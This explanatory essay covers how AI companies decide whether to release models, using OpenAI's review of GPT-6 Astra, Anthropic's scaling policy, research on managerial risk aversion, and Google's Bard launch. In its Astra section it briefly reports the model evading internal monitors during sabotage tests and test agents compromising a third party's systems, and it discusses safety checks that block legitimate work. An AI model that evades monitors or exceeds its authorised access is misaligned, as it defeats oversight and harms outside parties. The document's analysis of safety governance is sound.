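# Divisional risk metrics and incentives in AI developers' safety review

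## How an AI company decides that a model is safe to release

In a safety review, an AI company's staff test a new model or feature, weigh its risks and decide whether to release it or use it internally. The model is usually a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and can then write, code or carry out tasks on a computer. Developers of these models include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

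At an AI company, researchers measure what a model can do, security engineers guard it, product teams want to ship it, and executives make the final decision. Each group has its own measures of risk and its own reasons to approve or oppose releasing it. The question is whether this division of labour blocks projects that the company as a whole would accept, whether it lets through risks that no team regards as its own, and whether adding up risk at company level helps with either problem.

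Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These policies deal with extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Other parts of the company's safety work cover lesser harms.

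### One model, from first test to system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the preceding month, it had published more about its reasoning than companies usually do. The framework prescribes how the company decides whether a model is safe to release.

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model. Staff set "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, has not crossed it,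 or needs deeper study by experts.

The framework has two such thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra in cybersecurity. In later tests, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material before. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, during which Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened web browser, and it built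 a complete attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying machine. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Next, under the framework, staff list the ways severe harm could come about, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure every safeguard and how well it has to perform. They record all this in a Safeguards Report. For Astra, OpenAI had to guard against people using the model to attack others and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second danger had a recent precedent in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident, when AI agents taking an OpenAI hacking test compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest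 models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and extended automated monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The Safety Advisory Group then reads both reports and judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met the standard, but it did not name the person who had signed off.

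In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had, and it expected to update the framework before a model got that far. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI described a revision of the framework as still to come. The company stopped work and imposed new requirements before it restarted its largest run on 28 August, but it was still working out the standard while the model that had to meet it was waiting for release.

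In the last stage, the developer publishes a system card, which is the safety document for one model or launch. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on release day. Its summary, which the company also posted separately as *Safety overview* (2026), includes the unfavorable finding that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI corrected some health-test scores in the card on 22 September, after the release. Outsiders also learn little from a card about the decision maker's reasoning. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that, because of time pressure and AI-written documents, a good safety document is now weaker evidence that the people behind it understand the system.

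### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but in May 2026 the company still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic ties its procedure to a Risk Report, a periodic document on the overall catastrophic risk from its models, rather than to each launch.

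| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and, where needed, a Safeguards Report | In-house experts, in a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, comment on the draft |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
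| Who stands above them | A board committee can review decisions; the board can reverse them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, and in one case must approve the report |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, including approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. Anthropic needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose the same danger. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Its conditions include making a public announcement and staying more protective than the rival, but they don't include a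 board vote.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group for renewable one-year terms, and it can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having authority to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

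It is less clear who makes the final decision at Google DeepMind and Meta. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that the policies generally leave unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft received partial credit on that point. The scores are based on what companies had written by 2025, and their actual practice may be better or worse. They are therefore not enough to identify which office makes the final decision at Google DeepMind or Meta in late 2026.

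### Metric, criterion and target

Three kinds of measure run through these decisions, and people often talk about them as if they were one.

A risk metric is a number or score that describes how risky a product is. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure describes how the model behaved in testing, but it doesn't settle whether a 91.5% refusal rate is high enough.

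A company decides whether a model is safe to release by applying a launch criterion, which is the level a metric must reach, or the condition a reviewer must find satisfied, before release. A rule that no model ships below 90% on the hacking test would be a numerical launch criterion. OpenAI's published criterion for Astra is qualitative and requires that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. The framework calls for a performance threshold for each safeguard, but *Path to Astra* doesn't state one for the 91.5% score, so outsiders have to guess how the score led to the decision.

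A team target is a measure used to judge a team and its staff. For example, a product manager's bonus might depend on launching an assistant by the end of June, or a safety manager's on a year without a public incident. Such targets can affect how hard someone argues in the release meeting, even though they don't describe the model or belong in a system card. The published documents contain similar measures. OpenAI, for instance, aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. A company could easily judge its monitoring staff by that figure, but it is not public whether OpenAI does.

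Using one measure as a proxy for another can reward the wrong behavior. A team whose bonus rises with the refusal rate can earn it by training the model to refuse more requests of every kind, including a security engineer's request for help patching a server. The metric improves and the model meets its launch criterion, but the product gets worse. OpenAI guards against this in testing by plotting safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both.

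### Two kinds of error, and who takes the blame

Whether a decision is mistaken is judged against the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk its leadership has decided to accept. A risk is firm-wide acceptable if it fits within that total. A false rejection blocks a project whose risks the company would have accepted with full information, and a false approval passes one whose risks it would have refused with the same information.

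Both definitions judge a decision by what the company wants, which may differ from what the public wants. A launch can therefore be a correct approval by the company's standards and still impose a risk that society should not accept. OpenAI's own documents differ on which harms count. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while its Preparedness Framework uses a threshold of thousands of deaths. Neither framework's figure specifies the probability at which the company should refuse a release. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate. This affects all the cases that follow, because where leaders have not written down their risk tolerance, anyone who alleges a false rejection or a false approval is partly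 guessing at what they would have wanted.

Reviewers are also likely to be blamed more for a wrongful approval than for a wrongful refusal. Take a feature, with invented figures, that would earn a company $10 million if it works and has a 1 in 50 chance of failing at a cost of $100 million. The expected gain is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or $7.8 million, so the leadership would approve it if the company could bear the loss. But a reviewer who approves it takes a 2% chance of a public failure with their name on the form, while one who refuses it takes almost no personal risk, because few people would notice the lost gain. If *p* is the chance of failure, *B* the blame for it, *q* the chance that anyone notices a wrongful refusal and *b* the blame for that, a reviewer who cared only about blame would approve when *pB* is less than *qb*. That condition leaves out the company's gains and losses,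 and when *q* is close to zero, the reviewer would refuse a feature with almost any risk of failure.

If the chance of failure rises to 1 in 5, the company should expect to lose $12 million (0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $100 million), so it should refuse the release. The head of the product team still has a four in five chance of a successful launch to show for the year. If the launch fails, the reviewer who approved it shares the blame, whereas a refusal would certainly have prevented the launch. The product team therefore feels the effect of a false rejection immediately but may never bear the full consequences of a false approval.

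This argument is based on incentives, which don't fully determine how people behave. Reviewers may care about the product, product managers have to deal with its failures, and a company can change reviewers' incentives by asking them to account for what they block. The frameworks contain some evidence on both sides. Anthropic's reporting channel is for breaches of its policy, so it is much more useful to an employee who suspects a false approval than to one who thinks a review was too strict. However, OpenAI instructs its Safety Advisory Group to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, which discourages needless refusals.

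The effects of caution are sometimes visible. When a flagship model is delayed, everyone at the company knows. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security rules, and warned users that Astra's safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A false rejection that leaves no trace is more likely to be a small feature that a team dropped after one discouraging meeting.

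### What is known about how companies judge safety staff

Very little is public about safety reviewers' incentives. OpenAI's framework and the main text of Anthropic's policy set out who writes the reports, who reads them and who decides, but not how the companies appraise, pay or promote the people who do the safety work. These documents don't show whether a reviewer at either company gains from catching a danger, from clearing launches on time or from neither.

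The frameworks do contain a few rules that affect incentives indirectly. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year, renewable terms, so their reappointment depends on the same leaders whose plans they assess. This might soften their advice, though the framework contains no evidence that it has. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

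When Anthropic picks external reviewers for its Risk Reports, it looks for people with "reputational and other incentives" to be candid and rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company. An employee who drafts the report is paid by Anthropic and quite possibly owns shares in it. The policy's governance rules set no comparable test for that employee, and it is hard to see how they could.

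## Why division heads refuse risks that the whole company would take

The economist Richard Thaler once described a hypothetical investment to the division heads of a profitable print-media company. It had a 50% chance of making $2 million and a 50% chance of losing $1 million. Three of them said they would take it. Thaler then asked the chief executive, who was also in the room, how many of these projects he would want if their outcomes were independent, and he said he would want all of them.

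Thaler published the story in his book *Misbehaving* (2015). The book had 23 executives, according to Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation*, but Thaler said 22 when he retold the story in Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017). An earlier version by Thaler's friend, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, had 25 managers, all of whom refused, according to LitCharts' summary of his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The best figure is 23, because it comes from Thaler's own written account and is the only one of the three that fits the book's statement that the company would have had less than a 5% chance of losing money overall.

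Each project has an expected profit of $0.5 million (0.5 × $2 million − 0.5 × $1 million), so the 23 projects together have an expected profit of $11.5 million. If *k* of them succeed, the company makes 2*k* − (23 − *k*), or 3*k* − 23, million dollars, so it loses money only if seven or fewer succeed. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 4.7%, and the chance of losing more than $10 million is about 1 in 770. The 20 executives who refused gave up $10 million of expected profit between them. Each refusal was a false rejection, because the chief executive knew the odds and would have said yes.

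### Loss aversion and narrow framing

Psychologists explain such refusals by loss aversion and narrow framing. Loss aversion is the tendency to fear a loss more than one values a gain of the same size. Narrow framing means judging each risky choice alone instead of as one of many that the same organisation makes. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* (2012) gives an example of how the two interact. A manager can invest $50 million in a project that has equal chances of returning nothing or a fixed sum. A return of $100 million would break even on average, but a typical manager wants almost $170 million before agreeing. If the same manager decides on ten such projects together, $103 million per project is enough.

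The $170 million figure implies that the manager weighs a dollar lost about 2.4 times as heavily as a dollar gained, since it sets a gain of $120 million against a loss of $50 million. A manager with that weighting would reject one of Thaler's projects, because 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.4 × 1 is below zero. The same manager would find all 23 together very attractive, because successes cancel out so many of the failures that only someone who weighed losses about 70 times as heavily as gains would turn the whole set down. Ordinary loss aversion is therefore enough to cause a refusal only when the manager considers one project at a time.

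The economist Paul Samuelson described the same pattern in 1963. A colleague of his refused a coin toss that would pay $200 or cost $100, but said he would accept 100 of them, which together have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Most people lack this colleague's feel for statistics. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) describes an experiment in which Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler offered students a package of 150 small gambles that paid $6 on average and had a 1 in 300 chance of losing money. Only 49% accepted, and on average the students thought the chance of a loss was 1 in 4. When the researchers showed students a picture of the possible totals, 90% accepted. A company that wants its managers to think of the whole portfolio may therefore have to show them its possible totals.

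Kahneman and Lovallo set out the general theory in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They argued that people treat each problem as unique and so make two "isolation errors" with opposite effects. When people evaluate a risk, they forget the other risks that could offset it and become too timid. When they make a forecast, they imagine their own plan succeeding instead of asking how similar plans turned out, and so become too optimistic. How much risk an organisation takes depends on the balance between the two errors. In a safety review, a product team that underestimates a danger and a reviewer who overreacts to it could both be making the mistake of considering the case in isolation.

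Koller and Lovallo also tested how managers respond to the size of a bet. They asked 1,500 executives from 90 countries to imagine investing $100 million with some chance of getting back $400 million and some chance of losing everything. A manager who cared only about the average result would accept up to a 75% chance of loss. The executives would accept only 18%, and just 9% of them would accept 40% or more. The answers hardly changed when the sums were a tenth as large. Such caution may be sensible with $100 million, since losing it could put some companies in distress, but a large company can afford to lose $10 million many times over. The question was hypothetical, but there is also some evidence from real decisions. Ross (1986) interviewed twelve manufacturers about investments in saving energy and examined their internal records. The manufacturers required a return close to their cost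 of capital on large projects and a higher return on small ones, which is roughly the reverse of what the pooling argument recommends.

### What a failed project costs its manager

Thaler's executives had a simpler explanation for their refusals. A success might earn them praise or a bonus of at most three months' salary, while a failure could get them fired. Suppose that losing the job would cost a manager a year's salary (an invented figure). If the chance of success is *p*, a manager who cared only about these outcomes would accept the risk when 3*p* is greater than 12(1 − *p*), in months of salary, that is, when *p* is above 80%. At 50% the manager would refuse, even with a good grasp of statistics and no particular aversion to losses. Thaler calls this a "dumb principal" problem. In economics, the principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts. Here that is the chief executive,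 who in Thaler's view had created the incentives he was now unhappy about.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler describes a chief executive who approves a sensible gamble, sees it fail years later because a competitor had a better product, and then remembers never having liked the idea. Managers who foresee this expect to take the blame alone. If a project needs the consent of several such managers, any one of them can stop it.

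Bengt Holmström and Joan Ricart i Costa (1986) showed that managers can become too cautious even if nobody threatens to dismiss them. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, summarises their model. At first nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is, and everyone learns this from how the manager's projects turn out. The manager sees some indication of a possible project's quality and can either report it truthfully to the owner to get approval or ignore the project. If the manager's pay always equals the latest estimate of what the manager is worth to the company, every project becomes a gamble on future pay, so a manager who dislikes risk will ignore too many good projects.

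Part of the model's solution is a wage that can rise but never fall. This removes the manager's fear of failure so thoroughly that he or she wants to invest too much, and the owner has to ration money. The same manager can thus make false rejections under one pay scheme and false approvals under another. An AI company that stopped penalising its reviewers for failures, and changed nothing else, might end up with false approvals.

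False rejections are hard to count because managers can ignore a project instead of formally rejecting it. Koller and Lovallo observe that cautious organisations often discard attractive projects before anyone has formally proposed them. An audit of a review committee's rejections would miss all of these projects.

### When caution is rational

Some caution that looks excessive is sensible, because estimates of a project's value contain errors. If a project looks unusually good, this is partly because it is good and partly because somebody has probably overestimated it. Rasmusen turned this into a rule for a manager who has no fear of risk at all. Let *s* be the known value of carrying on as before, *m* the average value of new projects, σ_u the typical error in an estimate and σ_e the typical spread in the true values of projects. If values and errors both follow bell curves, the manager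 should accept a new project only if its estimated value exceeds

*s* + (σ_u² / σ_e²)(*s* − *m*).

With *s* at 100, *m* at 90 and both σ_u and σ_e at 15, a project has to look worth 110 before its expected value is 100. If the typical error σ_e is only 5, the threshold falls to 101, and if it is 40, the threshold rises to 171. Extra caution is justified under this rule only where the average new project is worse than the status quo. The rule doesn't justify the caution of Thaler's executives, because he told them the exact odds. In real companies nobody knows the odds, and finance officers seem to be aware of this. In Pruitt and Gitman's (1987) survey of large American companies, 80% of the officers thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high, and 37% thought the exaggeration was deliberate.

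Bosses can also be wrong about how timid their staff are. *A timidity error in evaluations* (2003) found in two studies that people who evaluate others' decisions may judge them to be too risk averse when they are not. A chief executive who complains about an overcautious safety team could be making this mistake, or could know less than the team does about how unreliable the test results are.

### The risk aversion tax

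*Your Company Is Too Risk-Averse* (2020), a Harvard Business Review article by Lovallo, Koller, Robert Uhlaner and Kahneman, defines the "risk aversion tax" as the difference in value between the choices the chief executive would favour and the choices managers actually make. To estimate it, a company asks the chief executive and managers at various levels how much risk they would accept, using questions like Thaler's, and compares the answers. Conversable Economist's *Are Firms Too Risk-Averse?* quotes the article at length.

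The article's best-known figure is a tax of 32%. The article assessed all the investments that one "high-performing company" had made in a year, and concluded that the company could have improved its performance by nearly a third by following the chief executive's risk tolerance instead of that of junior managers. The consultant Chris Bradley, in a remark reproduced by MBA Depot, attributes the same figure to a test by Lovallo at an investment bank. Either way, the figure is an estimate of what one company would have gained in one year by choosing differently, and it doesn't show how large the tax is at other companies, including AI developers.

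The calculation also assumes that the chief executive's attitude to risk is the right one. This is reasonable if the question is what the company's leadership would accept, but chief executives make mistakes too. Thaler told Outlook Business that overconfidence is the biggest source of bad decisions by managers, and that overconfident chief executives pay too much for acquisitions. If a junior manager refused to support such a deal, the refusal would count towards the tax. Similarly, if a chief executive were desperate to launch a model before a competitor, every careful reviewer's caution would count towards it.

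One kind of proposed remedy changes what decision makers look at. Lovallo and colleagues want project proposals to show the range of likely outcomes, including the chances of a loss and of a very large gain, instead of a single target that a manager has set low enough to reach. Koller and Lovallo had earlier suggested that managers submit a riskier version of each proposal along with the main one, and that a company ignore risk and look only at the average result for any investment below 5% to 10% of its total investment budget. They wanted the finance office to track how the projects add up.

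Other remedies change how the company judges its managers. Lovallo and colleagues would give lower-level managers credit for delivering a project on time and according to plan, even if it makes no money for reasons outside their control. Oil companies already judge exploration executives on groups of wells, as many as 20 at one company, and Koller and Lovallo think this is why those executives are more willing to take risks. Thaler advises writing down the goals and assumptions behind a decision when it is made, so that everyone can later tell a bad decision from bad luck.

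A safety team could use several of these ideas without taking more risk. A written record of what reviewers knew would protect someone who approved a feature for good reasons and expose someone who ignored a warning. The 5% rule is more dangerous because it measures a project by the size of the investment, and a cheap AI project can cause a great deal of harm.

### Departments that disagree about risk

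Companies also lose money when their departments have different attitudes to risk. Rabin and Bazerman observe that salespeople tend to seek risk, because they want to book the sale even if the customer might not pay, while legal and compliance departments tend to avoid it. Rabin and Bazerman show that these attitudes don't balance each other, using the example of an executive who has two meetings in one morning.

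At the first meeting, the executive can choose a certain profit of $70 million or an even chance of $64 million or $78 million, and takes the gamble. At the second, the executive turns down an investment with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. Together, these decisions leave the company with an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. If the executive had taken the certain profit and then accepted the investment, the company would have had an even chance of $64 million or $80 million. The worst outcome would have been the same and the best outcome $2 million higher. When attitudes to risk vary between decisions, a different combination of choices would usually earn more without adding any risk.

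In AI companies, departments that seek risk and departments that avoid it often have to agree on the same product. A product manager with a launch target resembles Rabin and Bazerman's salesperson, and a safety reviewer is more like the lawyer. Thaler's division heads were somewhere in between, because they would run the project themselves and get at least a small bonus if it succeeded. This comparison is only an inference. The experiments and surveys were about investments, and the participants were managers and students, so the results cannot establish how safety reviewers behave.

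### Which safety risks average out

Pooling makes sense for an AI company when the failures are independent, each loss is limited, and the company itself pays for it. Many small features meet these conditions fairly well. For instance, a shopping assistant might quote the wrong refund policy, and the company would have to honour it.

The hypothetical feature from the previous section had a 1 in 50 chance of costing $100 million and would otherwise earn $10 million. If a company launched 50 such features and their failures were independent, it would expect to make $390 million. The chance of at least one failure would be 64%, so some reviewer would probably have to explain an embarrassing approval. Yet the company would lose money overall only if five or more features failed, which has about a 0.3% chance of happening. If reviewers blocked all 50 because each feared having to explain a failure,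 they would be making the same mistake as Thaler's executives on a larger scale.

Now suppose that all 50 features run on one language model, and that they fail only if someone discovers a particular flaw in that model. The expected profit is still $390 million, but the company has a 2% chance of losing $5 billion at once. Rabin and Bazerman similarly point out that a hundred of Samuelson's bets, all placed on a single coin toss, add up to a huge risk. AI products often share a model, training data and safety filters, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

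Even moderate correlation between projects removes much of the benefit of pooling them. If *n* projects each have a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how far results typically fall from the average) and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is σ√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ). For Thaler's 23 projects, σ is $1.5 million. If the projects are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $7.2 million, well below the expected gain of $11.5 million. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to $19.8 million, and a loss is no longer a remote possibility. Banks face the same problem when several trading desks hold positions that lose value together.

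The second condition, limited losses, fails for catastrophes. Pooling works in Thaler's example because a $2 million success pays for two $1 million failures. No number of successful launches makes up for an accident that kills thousands of people. Rabin and Bazerman argue that almost all corporate caution is a mistake, but they make exceptions for true catastrophes and for risks to the company's survival. Koller and Lovallo likewise think chief executives should be cautious about large, unique investments. The severe harms covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework belong among these exceptions.

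The third condition fails whenever somebody else bears the loss. In an insurance example from Rabin and Bazerman, a second company, the reinsurer, pays whatever part of a claim exceeds $5 million. A claimant who would win $6 million on average in court, and possibly as much as $20 million, is willing to settle for $5 million. The two companies together would do better to accept. But the first insurer can't lose more than $5 million in court and might lose less, so it has a reason to refuse and let the reinsurer carry the risk.

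An AI developer is in a similar position if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Take another invented example, in which a company worth $50 billion has a project with a 99% chance of earning $1 billion and a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so the project's expected value to the company is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50, or about half a billion dollars. Counting all of the damage, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 500, a loss of about $4 billion. The project could be firm-wide acceptable even though it is very bad for the public, and a division head who blocked it would add to the company's risk aversion tax.

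Rabin and Bazerman's case for boldness also relies on shareholders owning stock in many companies, so that they hardly notice if one project fails. This argument works for a failed product but is much weaker for an attack or accident that damages the rest of the economy, because the shareholders' other companies would suffer too.

### Ten teams and one limit

A company has to add up its severe risks even though they don't cancel out. Suppose its leadership will tolerate a 1% chance per year of a severe event, and ten teams run projects that could cause one. The simplest way to enforce the limit is to divide it equally, allowing each team a risk of no more than 0.1% per year.

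One team then proposes a valuable project with a risk of 0.3%. Its reviewers block the project because the risk is three times the limit. The other nine teams are doing safer work, with a risk of only 0.02% each. If the project had gone ahead and the risks were independent, the company's total chance of a severe event would have been 1 − (1 − 0.003)(1 − 0.0002)⁹, or about 0.48%. This is less than half of what the leadership would accept, so the reviewers have made a false rejection.

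A second company tolerates the same 1% risk but allows each of its ten teams up to 0.5%, which seems strict for a single team. All ten use their full allowance, so the total risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, nearly five times what the leadership would accept. An auditor who checked each team against its limit would find no violations.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for each team | 0.1% | 0.5% |
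| Risk of the planned work | 0.3% for one team, 0.02% for each of nine | 0.5% for each of ten teams |
| Total if the risks are independent | 0.48% | 4.9% |
| Possible total if they are not | 0.3% to 0.48% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Result of judging each team alone | False rejection | False approval |

The fourth row of the table follows from the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no greater than the sum of their separate chances and no smaller than the largest of them. The first company would therefore stay under 1% however its risks were related, but the second company's total depends heavily on how its risks are related. If all ten of its teams relied on the same safeguard and could fail only together, the chance of a severe event would be 0.5%, which is within the limit, but all ten failures would happen at once. Limiting the chance of an event would then not be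 enough, and the leadership would also need to know how bad the event could be.

Both errors become visible when someone adds up the figures. Aggregated risk reporting is meant to do this by combining the risks of all units, models or uses into one account for the top decision makers. In McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, Koller says that an investment project should be judged by its contribution to the risk of the whole portfolio, rather than by its risk alone. The first company could lend the 0.3% project some of the allowance that other teams were not using. It would have to keep the account up to date, though, because if the nine other teams later used their full 0.1% each, the total would rise to about 1.2% and at least one team would have to reduce its risk.

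This calculation depends on accurate risk estimates. If the true risk of the first company's project is 0.9% instead of 0.3%, the total comes to just over 1%, and the reviewers were right to block it. Such underestimates are likely because, as Rasmusen explains, the teams that ask for an exception will disproportionately be those that have underestimated their risk. They may also be making the optimistic forecasts that Kahneman and Lovallo describe. A strict limit for each team can compensate for these errors by accident, so a company that relaxes it should have someone outside the team check the estimate and should leave a margin below the 1%.

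AI developers are far from being able to do this sum for severe harms, because Stelling and colleagues found that they have barely begun to define how much risk they would tolerate. The sum would also leave out any risk that no team has estimated. One team might build an AI agent and find it safe because it has no access to important systems. Another team might then give it that access because it considers the agent already approved, and both teams could truthfully report a risk close to zero.

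## Google's chatbot, held back for years and launched in 2023

Google's researchers had a working chatbot years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the company would not let the public use it. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google launched its own chatbot, Bard. The delay could be a damaging example of narrow framing, with reviewers turning down one risky proposal after another until a rival got ahead. But in Thaler's story the division heads refused risks that the chief executive wanted them to take, whereas at Google the executives themselves refused.

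### Meena and LaMDA

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes the chatbot's early years in detail, with much of the account coming from unnamed current and former employees. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started building a chatbot named Meena as a side project. That year Google published seven AI principles, which included avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. Some colleagues worried about the project because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler.

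Google first described Meena publicly in a 2020 research paper. Its makers wanted to release it, even if only to researchers, as OpenAI had done with an earlier model, GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, said that Google's leadership rejected the proposal because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. De Freitas and Shazeer pushed Google to give outside researchers access to it and to build it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer later pushed for a public demo too, but executives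 would not approve it. At Google's annual conference in May 2021, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise to release their chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released chatbots the following year. Shazeer later returned to Google, and Fortune (2026) discussed his second departure in June 2026.

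Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company again came close to releasing a version of the chatbot in May 2022 but decided against it when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. Google, which fired Lemoine after he published his conversations with LaMDA, said his concerns had no merit. Explaining the years of refusals, a company spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, that Google had held it back for various reasons, and that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

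### ChatGPT and the faster review

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Pichai decided within nine days that Google would immediately prepare a set of AI products. He turned to Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, who had to persuade a panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council to drop its usual caution. Walker was also a member of that council, according to an earlier New York Times report in Deccan Herald.

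The earlier report describes a slide presentation from the period Google staff called a "code red". Google planned more than 20 new products for 2023. For a demonstration of search with a chatbot, its priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. It set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as hate and toxicity rather than prevent them. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. Problems in all three areas can harm the public, but they could also lead to legal action against Google.

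Google also created a fast review route called the "Green Lane", according to another copy of the report in Khaleej Times. The company pressed staff who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster, planned to let development teams do some reviews themselves, and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta, also found growing pressure to move faster.

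### Category scores and a disputed risk evaluation

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes how the standards changed. In December 2022, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which was charged with upholding the AI principles. Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for release. In some, such as child safety, a product still had to reach 100%. Gennai said that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might need to reach only 80 or 85% for a launch, rather than 99%.

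Gennai's suggestion would have relaxed the launch requirement without changing the risk metric or the product. Bloomberg didn't report what the percentages measured, how Bard scored, or whether Google formally adopted the lower figure. If the score were the share of test questions a product handled acceptably, lowering the requirement from 99% to 85% would allow 15 times as many failures.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and employees tested it before the public launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have caused a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that asked the company not to launch it. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the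 evaluation. Soon afterwards, Google opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

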